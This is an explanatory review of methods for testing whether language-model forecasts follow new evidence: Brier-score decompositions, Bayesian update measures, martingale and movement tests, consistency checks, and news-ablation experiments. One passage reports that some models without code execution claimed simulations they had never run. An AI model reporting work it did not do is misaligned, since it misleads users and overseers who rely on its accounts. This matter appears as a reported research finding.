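# Measuring whether language model forecasts follow evidence or repeat priors

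## What it means for a forecast to follow the evidence

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an outcome the forecaster does not yet know, such as a 20% chance that two warring countries sign a ceasefire by March. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make these forecasts, and in some tournaments they now score about as well as skilled people. Researchers have begun to ask where that accuracy comes from. A model may weigh the latest news, but it may also do well by repeating how often similar events usually happen or by copying a human forecast it found online. The difference matters because people tend to consult a forecaster when something has just changed, which is when a forecast that ignores the news is least useful.

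An accuracy score alone cannot show whether a forecaster follows the evidence. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions, so lower is better. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and 20 of the events happen. One knows that about a fifth of such events happen, answers 20% every time, and scores 0.16. The other reads the news and gives 80% to 20 questions that look alarming and 5% to the remaining 80. Ten events happen in each group, so this forecaster also scores 0.16. The news reader did find useful evidence, since events in the alarming group happened four times as often as in the rest (50% against 12.5%), but overconfidence worsened the score by as much as that evidence improved it.

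Two trained models can earn nearly the same score for different reasons. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open model on resolved news questions, varying only the formula used to reward forecasts. Two of the copies scored 0.1648 and 0.1653 on 965 new questions. According to a statistical breakdown of their errors, the first improved mainly by using more information about the outcomes, while the second had a larger reduction in random noise. The breakdown is an estimate, but the contrast appeared again when the team repeated both training runs with other random seeds.

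### Priors, and when to rely on them

A forecaster's *prior* is the probability it would give before seeing a particular piece of evidence. *Evidence* is information about the question that the forecaster did not have when it formed the prior, and the *update* is the change from the prior to the new forecast. These terms are relative to a point in time, so Tuesday's forecast, which already includes Tuesday's news, is the prior for Wednesday's news. *LEAP* (2026), a method that has a language model judge each piece of evidence separately, obtains the prior without showing the model any evidence, so that the evidence is not counted twice.

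People who write about language models use "prior" to mean at least three different things. One is a known base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened. Anyone can look up a base rate and give it to a model. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, did this by writing the historical rate for each type of statistical question into a forecasting agent's instructions.

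Sometimes they mean facts the model absorbed in training, such as who leads a party or how a central bank has tended to act. Li, Li and Cong (2026) come close to measuring this in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* They gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no news or search. On the later questions, four Claude models beat a constant base-rate forecast by 0.024 to 0.033 on the Brier score, while two older Qwen models did no better than the constant or did worse. The models had no new evidence to update on, so the Claude models' advantage came from the wording of the questions and what they had learned in training. Three of the four Claude models had training data that ran past the start of the test period, so some of their advantage could come from remembering outcomes. But the fourth had the earliest cutoff and the largest advantage, so memory is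 unlikely to be the main explanation.

The remaining sense is a *stance*, a general leaning that shows across unrelated questions. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) asked an older model for the probabilities of events and of their opposites. Each pair should add up to 1, but the totals were well below that. Most events in the question set did not happen, so a habit of giving low probabilities scored well, which the paper offers as a possible reason why the simplest prompt beat the elaborate ones. Models may get such leanings from people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between models' pattern of bias and that of human forecasters before ChatGPT, and interprets it as inheritance from a shared written record. The correlation is a rough estimate because the comparison covers only five categories of question.

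Relying on a prior is often right. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the example of a blood donor in a population where about 1 in 100,000 people has HIV. A positive screening result is roughly 500 times as likely in someone who has the virus as in someone who does not, but a donor who tests positive still has only about a 1 in 200 chance of having it. Much news is weaker evidence than that blood test. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which introduced the Brier score, Brier advised weather forecasters with no skill at telling one day from another to give the climatological frequency of rain every time, and those with some skill to depart from it.

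Each kind of prior fails differently. A base rate misleads when the case at hand differs from its class, or when the conditions that produced the rate no longer hold. Facts absorbed in training become outdated, as when a minister resigns after the training data ends. A stance is unrelated to the question, so whether it helps or hurts depends on which questions are asked. A prior of exactly 0 or 1 fails completely, because no evidence can shift it. A prior can also become redundant. In Murphy's tests, the base rates made almost no difference to the agent, which could search for better data itself.

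### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule fixes the size of the update, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is then:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of that evidence if the event will not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the evidence better than its negation does.

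If the prior probability of the ceasefire is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. A report then arrives that both delegations have booked rooms in Geneva, and such a report is six times as likely if a signing is coming as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

Now suppose a model reads the same report and answers 30%. We can measure how much of the required move it made using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because multiplying odds means adding log-odds. The prior is −1.39 and the correct answer is +0.41, a distance of 1.79, which is the logarithm of six. The model's 30% is −0.85, so it has moved 0.54, or about 30% of the way. A model that counted the report twice would multiply the odds by 36 and answer 90%, which is 200% of the way.

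Log-odds measure a forecast's response to evidence better than percentage points do. Evidence that multiplies the odds by six raises a prior of 2% to 11%, a prior of 20% to 60% and a prior of 80% to 96%. These moves are 9, 40 and 16 percentage points, but each is 1.79 in log-odds.

Separate pieces of evidence also add up on this scale, provided they are independent of each other given the outcome. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) states this condition when deriving the rule for a language-model forecaster. Two unrelated reports with ratios of 2 and 3 have a combined ratio of 6. Five newspapers that reprint one agency story count as a single report, so a model that counts each newspaper separately will update too far.

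The same probability can reflect a firm prior or a weak one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who has seen one head in two tosses gives a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, and so does one who has seen twenty heads in forty. If the next toss comes up heads, the first observer should raise the forecast to 60%, and the second to about 51%. How far new evidence should move a forecast thus depends on what the forecaster already knows, so two models that give the same forecast may both be right to give different ones after seeing the same new evidence.

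### What the scores measure

Brier's example has ten forecasts of rain, and it rained three times. A forecaster who always said 30% would score 0.21. (Brier counted rain and no-rain separately, so his 1950 paper gives double that, 0.42.) Always saying 20% would score slightly worse, at 0.22. The ten actual forecasts scored about 0.1. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

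A Brier score means little unless the reader knows the mix of questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* can expect a score of *b*(1−*b*). That is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A score of 0.10 would be very good on the coin-flip questions, but on the rare events it would be worse than always forecasting 5%.

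*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 30% of the events given a 30% chance should happen. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Paleka and colleagues show how much the two can differ using the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals and one question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred is elected, but has no discrimination, since the winner got the same probability as everyone else. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster is worse calibrated, since one in five of the "10%" cardinals became pope, but plainly more useful. The informed forecaster also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better),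 but the difference would be too small to notice in a large mixed set of questions.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that both properties show:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, computes the parts by sorting forecasts into ten bins. Reliability is the average squared gap between the mean forecast in a bin and the share of its events that happened, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall base rate, so it measures discrimination. Uncertainty is again *b*(1−*b*), which no forecaster can change.

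For the constant forecaster in the opening example, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the score equals the uncertainty, 0.16. For the news reader both are 0.0225, so they cancel and the score is also 0.16. Correcting the news reader's overconfidence, by replacing the 80% forecasts with 50% and the 5% forecasts with 12.5%, lowers the score to 0.1375. No such correction can help the constant forecaster, because those forecasts contain no information to recover. In the Polymarket data of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus models had a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215 on the later questions, for a score of 0.193. Discrimination removed about a sixth of the uncertainty from the score, and miscalibration added back roughly a third of that reduction.

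### Movement, proportion and accuracy

None of these scores measures updating. A test of updating can check whether the forecast changes when evidence arrives, whether it changes by the right amount, and whether the change makes it more accurate. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

Movement, or *responsiveness*, is the easiest property to measure and the easiest to misinterpret. If a rumour would circulate just as widely whether or not a ceasefire was close, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change. A well-made forgery might fool any forecaster once, but a forecast that rises by about the same amount for a real report, a false one and an uninformative rumour is responsive without tracking evidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) instructs its forecasting agent that "numerical movement is not evidence of a good update" and that a justified unchanged forecast is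 valid.

How far a forecast moves also depends on how the evidence was prepared. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven models increasingly full briefings on 40 resolved questions. In one version, the language model that wrote the briefings knew how each question had ended but was told not to reveal it, while in the other it did not know. The average probability on the true outcome started near 0.52 in both versions, then reached 0.69 with the informed briefings and only 0.57 with the blind ones. Jenkins and Cardei concede that the blind writer may have found weaker material, but even then the size of the move reflects the briefing as much as the model. It also depends on the starting forecast, since a model that already gives the true outcome a 90% probability has little room to move, however well it uses the evidence.

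*Proportion* means that a forecast moves by the right amount, so testing it requires knowing what that amount is. Coin tosses have an exact answer. Li and colleagues gave nine models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, which are the same evidence to an ideal observer. The models updated as if they had seen 20 to 53 tosses when given the list, and 9 to 151 when given the count. When they first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the range for both forms was 58 to 67, close to the true 64.

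News has no such answer key. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) instead compare the model's updates with changes in the human crowd's forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus. They do not use the outcome because it cannot show whether an update was justified. If the news justifies 60%, jumping to 100% is an error even if the event happens. The crowd seems a reasonable stand-in, though a rough one, since its forecast may have changed for reasons other than the article the model was given.

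*Gain in accuracy* depends on the outcome, and measuring it takes many questions because a correct update can worsen the score on any one of them. A correct update from 20% to 60% worsens the score from 0.04 to 0.36 if the event doesn't happen. Over many cases like the Geneva report, a forecaster who stays at 20% would average 0.40 and one who moves to 60% would average 0.24. The model that moves only to 30% and the one that double-counts the evidence and moves to 90% would both average 0.33. Both improve on 0.40 by the same amount, although the first updates too little and the second too much.

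Real models show such gains. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast the same events at several past dates, and access to dated news improved every model's Brier score. Forecasts made with the news got better as events unfolded, especially at dates where more new evidence had appeared, while the accuracy of forecasts made without it stayed flat. Jenkins and Cardei looked for the same link within single questions. Models that had moved toward the truth partway through the briefings ended with better scores, and the estimated effect roughly tripled when the analysis controlled for the quality of the prior. Part of that effect may be persistence, since a forecast that has reached the right side by the middle of a briefing tends to stay there.

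## Do changes of belief obey the rules of probability?

We can't measure a gain in accuracy until events resolve. Other tests can run on the day a model makes its forecasts, because they only check whether its probabilities are consistent with each other. If a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whatever happens next. The rules of probability also limit how a forecast can change over time.

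### Comparing updates with the model's own likelihoods

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood ratio, and for most news nobody knows the true one. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, got round this by taking the ratio from the model itself. For a piece of evidence x and two rival hypotheses A and B, they compared two quantities:

expected update = log [P(x given A) / P(x given B)]

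observed update = log [P(A given x) / P(B given x)] − log [P(A) / P(B)]

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between expected and observed updates over many cases. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

In one test item, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The prior is the probability the model gives each name after "My favourite author is". The likelihood is the probability it gives the phrase "social observers" after the text has named an author. The posterior is the probability it gives each name after the text has stated the evidence. The researchers took each measurement in a separate conversation, so the model could not see its earlier answers and make later ones match.

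The team tested five families of base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, on 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and context. The coefficients were all positive and rose with model size, from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

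A model can have a high coefficient even if its updates are the wrong size. One that always moved a third as far as its own likelihoods implied would still score 1. The slope of observed against expected updates measures their size, and it is 1 for a perfect Bayesian. It was below 0.5 for all ten models in the paper's main comparison, so they typically moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. Some of this shortfall may come from the method, because the shortfall was larger when the evidence was a less probable phrase, and a phrase's probability depends on its wording as well as its meaning. The trend with model size is a reason to expect more coherence from today's far larger models, but Imran and colleagues did not test any. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has since extended the coefficient to probabilities that a model states in words and those that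 a linear classifier extracts from its internal activations.

### Predicting the next update

A rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of its next update. If it expected its forecast to be higher tomorrow, it would have a reason to raise it today.

The ceasefire example shows why. The forecaster starts at 20%. Suppose a report of booked hotel rooms has a 60% chance of appearing if a signing is coming and a 10% chance if not, which gives the likelihood ratio of six used earlier. The overall chance of a report is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%. If the report appears, the forecast rises to 60%. If it does not, the forecast falls to 10%, because the absence of a report is weak evidence against a signing. The forecast therefore has a 20% chance of rising 40 points and an 80% chance of falling 10, so the average new forecast is still 20%.

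This holds for any evidence because the possible new forecasts, each weighted by the probability of the evidence that would produce it, add up to the total probability of the event, which is the old forecast. Mathematicians call a series with this property a *martingale*. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes this property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning when the order of the data carries no information, and cites a 2024 study in which language models violated it on simulated data.

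The property allows most updates to go the same way, as they do in the example, where the forecast falls four times out of five. Forecasts on questions with a deadline often drift down a little each quiet day and occasionally jump up. The property also holds only under the forecaster's own probabilities. A forecaster who gives 90% to events that happen 60% of the time will tend to lower those forecasts as evidence arrives, even if every update follows Bayes' rule. A test on real questions therefore checks the priors and the updating together.

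He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a regression:

update = constant + M × starting belief + error

The score is the slope M, which should be about zero for a rational forecaster. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise and beliefs that start low tend to fall, which the paper calls *belief entrenchment*. If M is negative, beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

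The team gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and had them reason step by step. A separate judge model read the reasoning and estimated the model's belief at the start and after each step. The team tested each model under three system prompts. All 18 combinations had positive scores, and 15 were statistically significant. The average was 0.037 per step. At that rate, a belief that starts at 80% gains about 1.5 percentage points per step relative to one that starts at 40%, and the effect can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. One prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief, but scores were also positive under the other two. When two copies of a model debated each other instead, none of the forecasting scores differed significantly from zero.

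Higher scores went with worse forecasts. Combinations with a score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the result of always answering 50%, while those with a score around 0.04 had Brier scores worse than 0.25. All of these forecasters were weak by current standards. The correlation across combinations also does not prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

A positive score is also not always a fault, because a model whose first guess is too close to 50% should become more confident as it thinks, and that alone would produce a positive score. The score's link with worse accuracy counts against this explanation here. However, He and colleagues tested how a model responds to its own reasoning and left its response to new outside evidence for later work.

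### How much movement is too much

A forecast that keeps changing should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, made this precise. They define the movement of a series of forecasts as the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1−p), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster:

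expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

The proof is short. For a single change in belief from p to q, movement minus reduction simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). The first factor is fixed before the evidence arrives, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so the product also averages zero.

Suppose a forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.7, back to 0.5, and then to 1 when the event happens. The movement is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.33. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0, so the excess movement is 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08. All of it comes from the return from 0.7 to 0.5, because the first factor is zero for any step that starts at 0.5. In effect, the test detects a tendency to drift back towards 50% and misses any error in an update that starts there.

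The excess of 0.08 is not evidence of irrationality, because the identity applies only to averages. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, and the movement is 0.3125 either way. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. The forecasts are correct in every case, yet only the average movement across paths equals the initial uncertainty of 0.1875. A single path can be evidence against a forecaster if its movement is very large. Starting from 50%, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, which would take about thirteen swings between 30% and 70%.

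With many paths, luck averages out, so researchers can test whether the mean excess differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 across all the paths before using the usual statistical test. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Prices for sports bets on the exchange Betfair showed no such excess after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

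Noise is a bigger problem with language models, which can give different answers to the same question. If each forecast contains an independent random error with variance σ², every update adds 2σ² of spurious movement on average. In tests by Murphy, repeated runs of one agent on the same market question had a typical standard deviation of 0.094. Errors of that size would add about 0.18 of movement over ten updates, while the largest possible reduction in uncertainty is 0.25. Averaging several runs at each date would remove most of this added movement. Random error in the starting belief also lowers the Martingale Score, so this error cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

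*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests, with corrections for these biases, to models that choose experiments and then see the results. The models over-reacted to new data, and the paper rules out entrenchment. Its setting differs from He and colleagues' in both the task and the arrival of new data, so the contrast does not settle whether models forecasting news over-react or become entrenched.

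A forecaster who ignores the news can pass both tests. Someone who gives 20% every day until the question resolves has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty before then, and a Martingale Score of zero. If 20% is the right base rate, the forecaster still passes when the outcome is included, because the final jump to 0 or 1 has an expected movement of 0.16, which equals the initial uncertainty. These tests can detect bad updating, but they cannot distinguish a forecaster who follows the evidence from one who repeats a well-chosen prior.

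### Tests with an exact answer

In games and simulations, as with coin tosses, each update has a correct size. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They compared these with a calculation based on the cards alone and a Bayesian one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly but reliably closer to the cards-only answer. The model did respond to the opponent, but its updates were three to six times too large and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. It also gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the reference answer was 66%.

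The updates were about the same size no matter how strong the evidence was. The study shows that this kind of failure can occur and how to find it. But Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and has no built-in reasoning mode, so the result is weak evidence of how common the failure is now.

Newer models do much better when they can reason. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of protein and gave models a prior over them, the results of simulated experiments and the probabilities needed to interpret those results. When models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 had to answer immediately, they often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they came close to the exact answer however many results they had seen. In a harder version with no exact formula, models that couldn't run code sometimes reported simulations they had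 never run, but Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal reasoner once it could write and run a program.

The experiment gives the model every likelihood, so the model mainly has to do the arithmetic. A second test, based on Twenty Questions, is closer to Imran and colleagues' method because the models had to make their own estimates of how well each answer fitted each animal. Reasoning helped there too, and the largest Gemma model stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for up to ten questions. This consistency doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, and in news forecasting, making accurate estimates is usually harder than updating consistently with them.

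### Forecasts that contradict each other

The same rules apply to forecasts made at the same time. The probabilities of any complete set of exclusive outcomes must add up to 1. An event cannot be more likely than another that it implies, and rewording a question should not change the answer. A forecaster who breaks these rules is vulnerable to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives 60% and 50% to two exclusive outcomes should be willing to pay $1.10 in total for two tickets, one on each outcome, that pay $1 if they win, even though at most one can win.

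Filbry and colleagues built 30 such sets from questions in ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, three models gave contradictory answers more than half the time on almost every rule. When they put the related questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 failed only one set. The models could evidently apply the rules when the chat included their earlier answers. Forecasting systems usually handle each question separately, so contradictions are common in practice.

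Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested whether removing contradictions between forecasts makes them more accurate. They cite earlier evidence that consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but making a forecaster consistent may not improve its accuracy. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

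The team started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web, and generated several related questions for each original one. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and to produce revised probabilities. Training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. On 1,587 test questions, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. The team also tried simpler methods and versions of their own with one part removed:

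| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must add up to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without the original reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten runs per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

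Consistency contributed little to accuracy. The two methods that removed every contradiction improved the Brier score by less than 3% or made it worse, and the trained model did just as well without a reward for consistency. Access to the original reasoning helped far more, presumably because it let the model judge which of two conflicting forecasts had better support. The related questions were not essential either, since a version that saw ten runs of the same question instead improved the score by 8.9%, statistically indistinguishable from the full method. Consistency is still useful in practice because it is hard to act on two forecasts that cannot both be right.

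A coherent forecaster can also be badly wrong. Suppose it starts the ceasefire question at 2% when 20% would be right, and thinks the hotel report is only twice as likely if a signing is coming, when it is really six times as likely. Bayes' rule then takes it to about 4%, where a well-informed forecaster would reach 60%. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient would not detect this error, because the update matches the forecaster's own likelihoods. Murphy found a practical version of this problem in a forecasting agent. Its forecasts were less accurate when the language model estimated the likelihoods and a formula combined them by Bayes' rule than when the model read the evidence and simply stated a new probability.

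## Giving and withholding new information

A coherent model may still ignore the news, and the most direct way to find out is to change the information it is given. Researchers pick a question about an event after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. They ask for a forecast, then ask again in a fresh session, this time including news from after the cutoff. The model has the same training both times, so a consistent difference between the forecasts should come from the added news. Researchers can also remove a single article and check whether the forecast and the written reasoning change, or follow a question day by day. An early example is *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), in which Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built a system that searched for news and came close to the accuracy of human crowds.

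Current models forecast better when given news. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested four models from different developers on 144 prediction-market questions from September 2026, with and without search results they had saved while the questions were still open. Without the results, the models had Brier scores between 0.258 and 0.300, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. With the results, the scores were between 0.217 and 0.244. The improvement was statistically clear for only two of the four models.

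*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Each model answered with no tools, with an archive of earlier pages, with a screened web search, and with both sources. Every model did better in all three search settings than with no tools. With both sources, GPT-6 Astra's Brier score improved from about 0.209 to 0.173, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 0.202 to 0.181.

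A small gain in such a test may only mean that the model did little searching. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the eight models without tools, but it read less than one page per question when it had them. Across the models, the gain correlated strongly with the number of pages read (rank correlation 0.83) and only weakly with accuracy without tools. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same saved results.

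### Noise, placebos and opposing articles

A forecast can change between two sessions even if nothing in the prompt does. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran the same small model twice on 500 questions with the same news, and its forecasts differed by an average of 0.06. A study that reported only the average size of the change would therefore find an "update" of about six points even if the model had received nothing new. Averaging repeated runs in each condition reduces this noise. Murphy's agent had a standard deviation of 0.094 between runs, so the difference between one run with news and one without would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 from noise alone. Averaging five runs in each condition would cut it to about 0.06, which is still too much to detect a five-point update on one question.

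Noise can account for much of the apparent effect of adding information. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), adding a real article that a forecasting system had missed changed about a fifth of its decisions. In a related check, rerunning the system with nothing added reversed 17% of the stock forecasts. The two rates cover different sets of forecasts, but they are close enough to suggest that one more real article often made little difference.

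The next control is a placebo, an irrelevant article of the same length, which shows whether a longer prompt changes the forecast by itself. Lu and Zhang used a stricter placebo of five articles that covered the right topic without favouring either outcome. These raised the average forecast by 0.03 to 0.07 in the three systems tested, so the models gave an event a higher probability when the prompt contained more text about it.

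Researchers can remove this bias by testing articles that point each way. In one of Lu and Zhang's three systems, articles supporting "yes" raised the forecast by 0.215 on average, while articles supporting "no" lowered it by only 0.097. The model seems to respond twice as strongly to good news for "yes", but the placebo alone had raised its forecasts by 0.036. Without that push, the two effects are 0.179 and 0.133. A simple formula gives the average response:

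directional movement = (forecast after supporting article − forecast after opposing article) / 2

The result here is 0.156. The prior does not appear in the formula, and any push that both kinds of article share cancels out.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, applied this measure to everyday inferences, such as whether it has rained, using pairs of sentences that make a conclusion more or less likely. Estimates from all 15 model set-ups moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 set-ups, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller when the prompt introduced the sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned. Discounting hearsay is sensible, but the data include only the direction in which each sentence should move a reader's estimate, so they cannot be used to judge whether any movement was the right size.

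### EvolveCast and the human crowd

Yuan and colleagues try to supply that missing standard with EvolveCast, a test that compares models' updates with those of the Metaculus crowd. It contains 203 yes-or-no questions, each with at least 100 human forecasts, and 1,613 pairs of a question and a news article. The team used new comments under each question as a sign that something had happened, then searched the preceding week's news and kept the article most similar to the comment. In a manual check of 20 pairs, 90% of the articles were relevant and recent.

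The team tested three small reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and an ordinary counterpart of each. In one condition, the team gave the model only the question and its opening date. In the other, they gave it the question and an article's title, headline and date. They recorded whether the model's confidence rose, fell or stayed the same, and compared this with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period.

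The models agreed poorly with the crowd. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model did best, moving in the same direction as the crowd 35% of the time, about as often as random guessing among three options would. The other reasoning models did so 34% and 25% of the time, and the ordinary models 22% to 26%. The squared gap between model and crowd also grew after the news for every model.

These figures use *stated* confidence, which each model gave as a number from 1 to 10. The team also computed a *logit-based* measure, the average probability the model assigned to the words of its own yes-or-no answer. For all six models, this measure agreed with the crowd less often, by about half a point to one point, so the authors call neither method a clear winner. The logit-based measure is also an imperfect substitute for a forecast, because it measures how confidently the model produced an answer.

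Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models update too little, but their figures do not show by how much. As Jhang points out, the main results never directly compare how far the models and the crowd moved. The two movements typically differed by about 15 or 16 points, which could mean that the models moved too little, too much or in the wrong direction. The models sometimes moved when the crowd had not, so they did not update too little in every case.

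Parts of the design may also make the updates look too small. One step on the ten-point scale is about ten percentage points, so a model could not raise its forecast by three. The crowd had read everything published since the question opened, while the model received one headline. The paper also rescales the crowd's forecasts with a formula that turns 100% into 73%, and describes no matching step for the models.

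The team tested whether more news would help. When they gave the models every headline collected since the question opened, in order, the two larger models agreed with the crowd less often. Asking the models only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all worked better, and the largest model's agreement rose from 34% to nearly 49%. The headlines evidently contained usable information that the models had trouble turning into numbers. However, the larger models answered "still" (no change) very often in this version, which would raise agreement whenever the crowd barely moved.

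A newer model shows a milder version of the same tendency. When Tao and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash keep notes between forecasts, its updates were on average 76% as large as the market's and went in the same direction 59% of the time. Without memory of its earlier forecasts, it moved 24% more than the market and matched the market's direction only half the time. Whether a model under-reacts or over-reacts can thus depend on the system built around it.

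### How much of the gain is news?

Added material can improve a forecast without telling the model anything new about current events. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, studied contracts on the prediction market Kalshi that pay out if a company uses a particular word in its next earnings call, such as "tariff" or "China". They had GPT-5.1 forecast 856 of these contracts a week before each call, varying what it could read:

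| Material | Brier score | Share of forecasts on the correct side |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.264 | 63.1% |
| Recent news | 0.237 | 66.2% |
| Transcript of the previous quarter's call | 0.204 | 70.0% |
| News and transcript | 0.199 | 70.1% |

The old transcript helped far more than the news. The transcript alone improved the score by 0.060, and adding news improved it by only another 0.005. News alone improved the score by 0.026, so most of its benefit was also available from the transcript. News accounts for between 7% and 41% of the total gain, depending on which source gets credit for this overlap.

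A transcript works largely as a base rate for one company. If executives mentioned tariffs last quarter, they will probably mention them again, and GPT-5.1 may not have had that information. The transcript therefore improves the forecast mainly by improving the model's prior. It also contains some evidence about the present, such as a product launch that management promised to discuss.

Some of the gain may have an even simpler explanation, which is that the added text moved the forecasts closer to the overall share of contracts that resolved "yes". The paper's accuracy figures and F1 scores (which measure how well the "yes" forecasts matched the actual "yes" outcomes) imply that this share was about 53% to 71%. Someone who knew the true share and gave it as every forecast would score between 0.21 and 0.25. GPT-5.1 did worse than that with nothing to read, and may not have beaten it with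 news alone. Testing the model with another company's transcript as a placebo, and comparing it with a simple rule that predicts "yes" if the word came up last time, would help separate these explanations.

### When news makes forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four older models 150 questions from January to July 2025, with and without ten news snippets from before each question opened. Averaged over GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the share of correct yes-or-no answers changed as follows:

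| Domain | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
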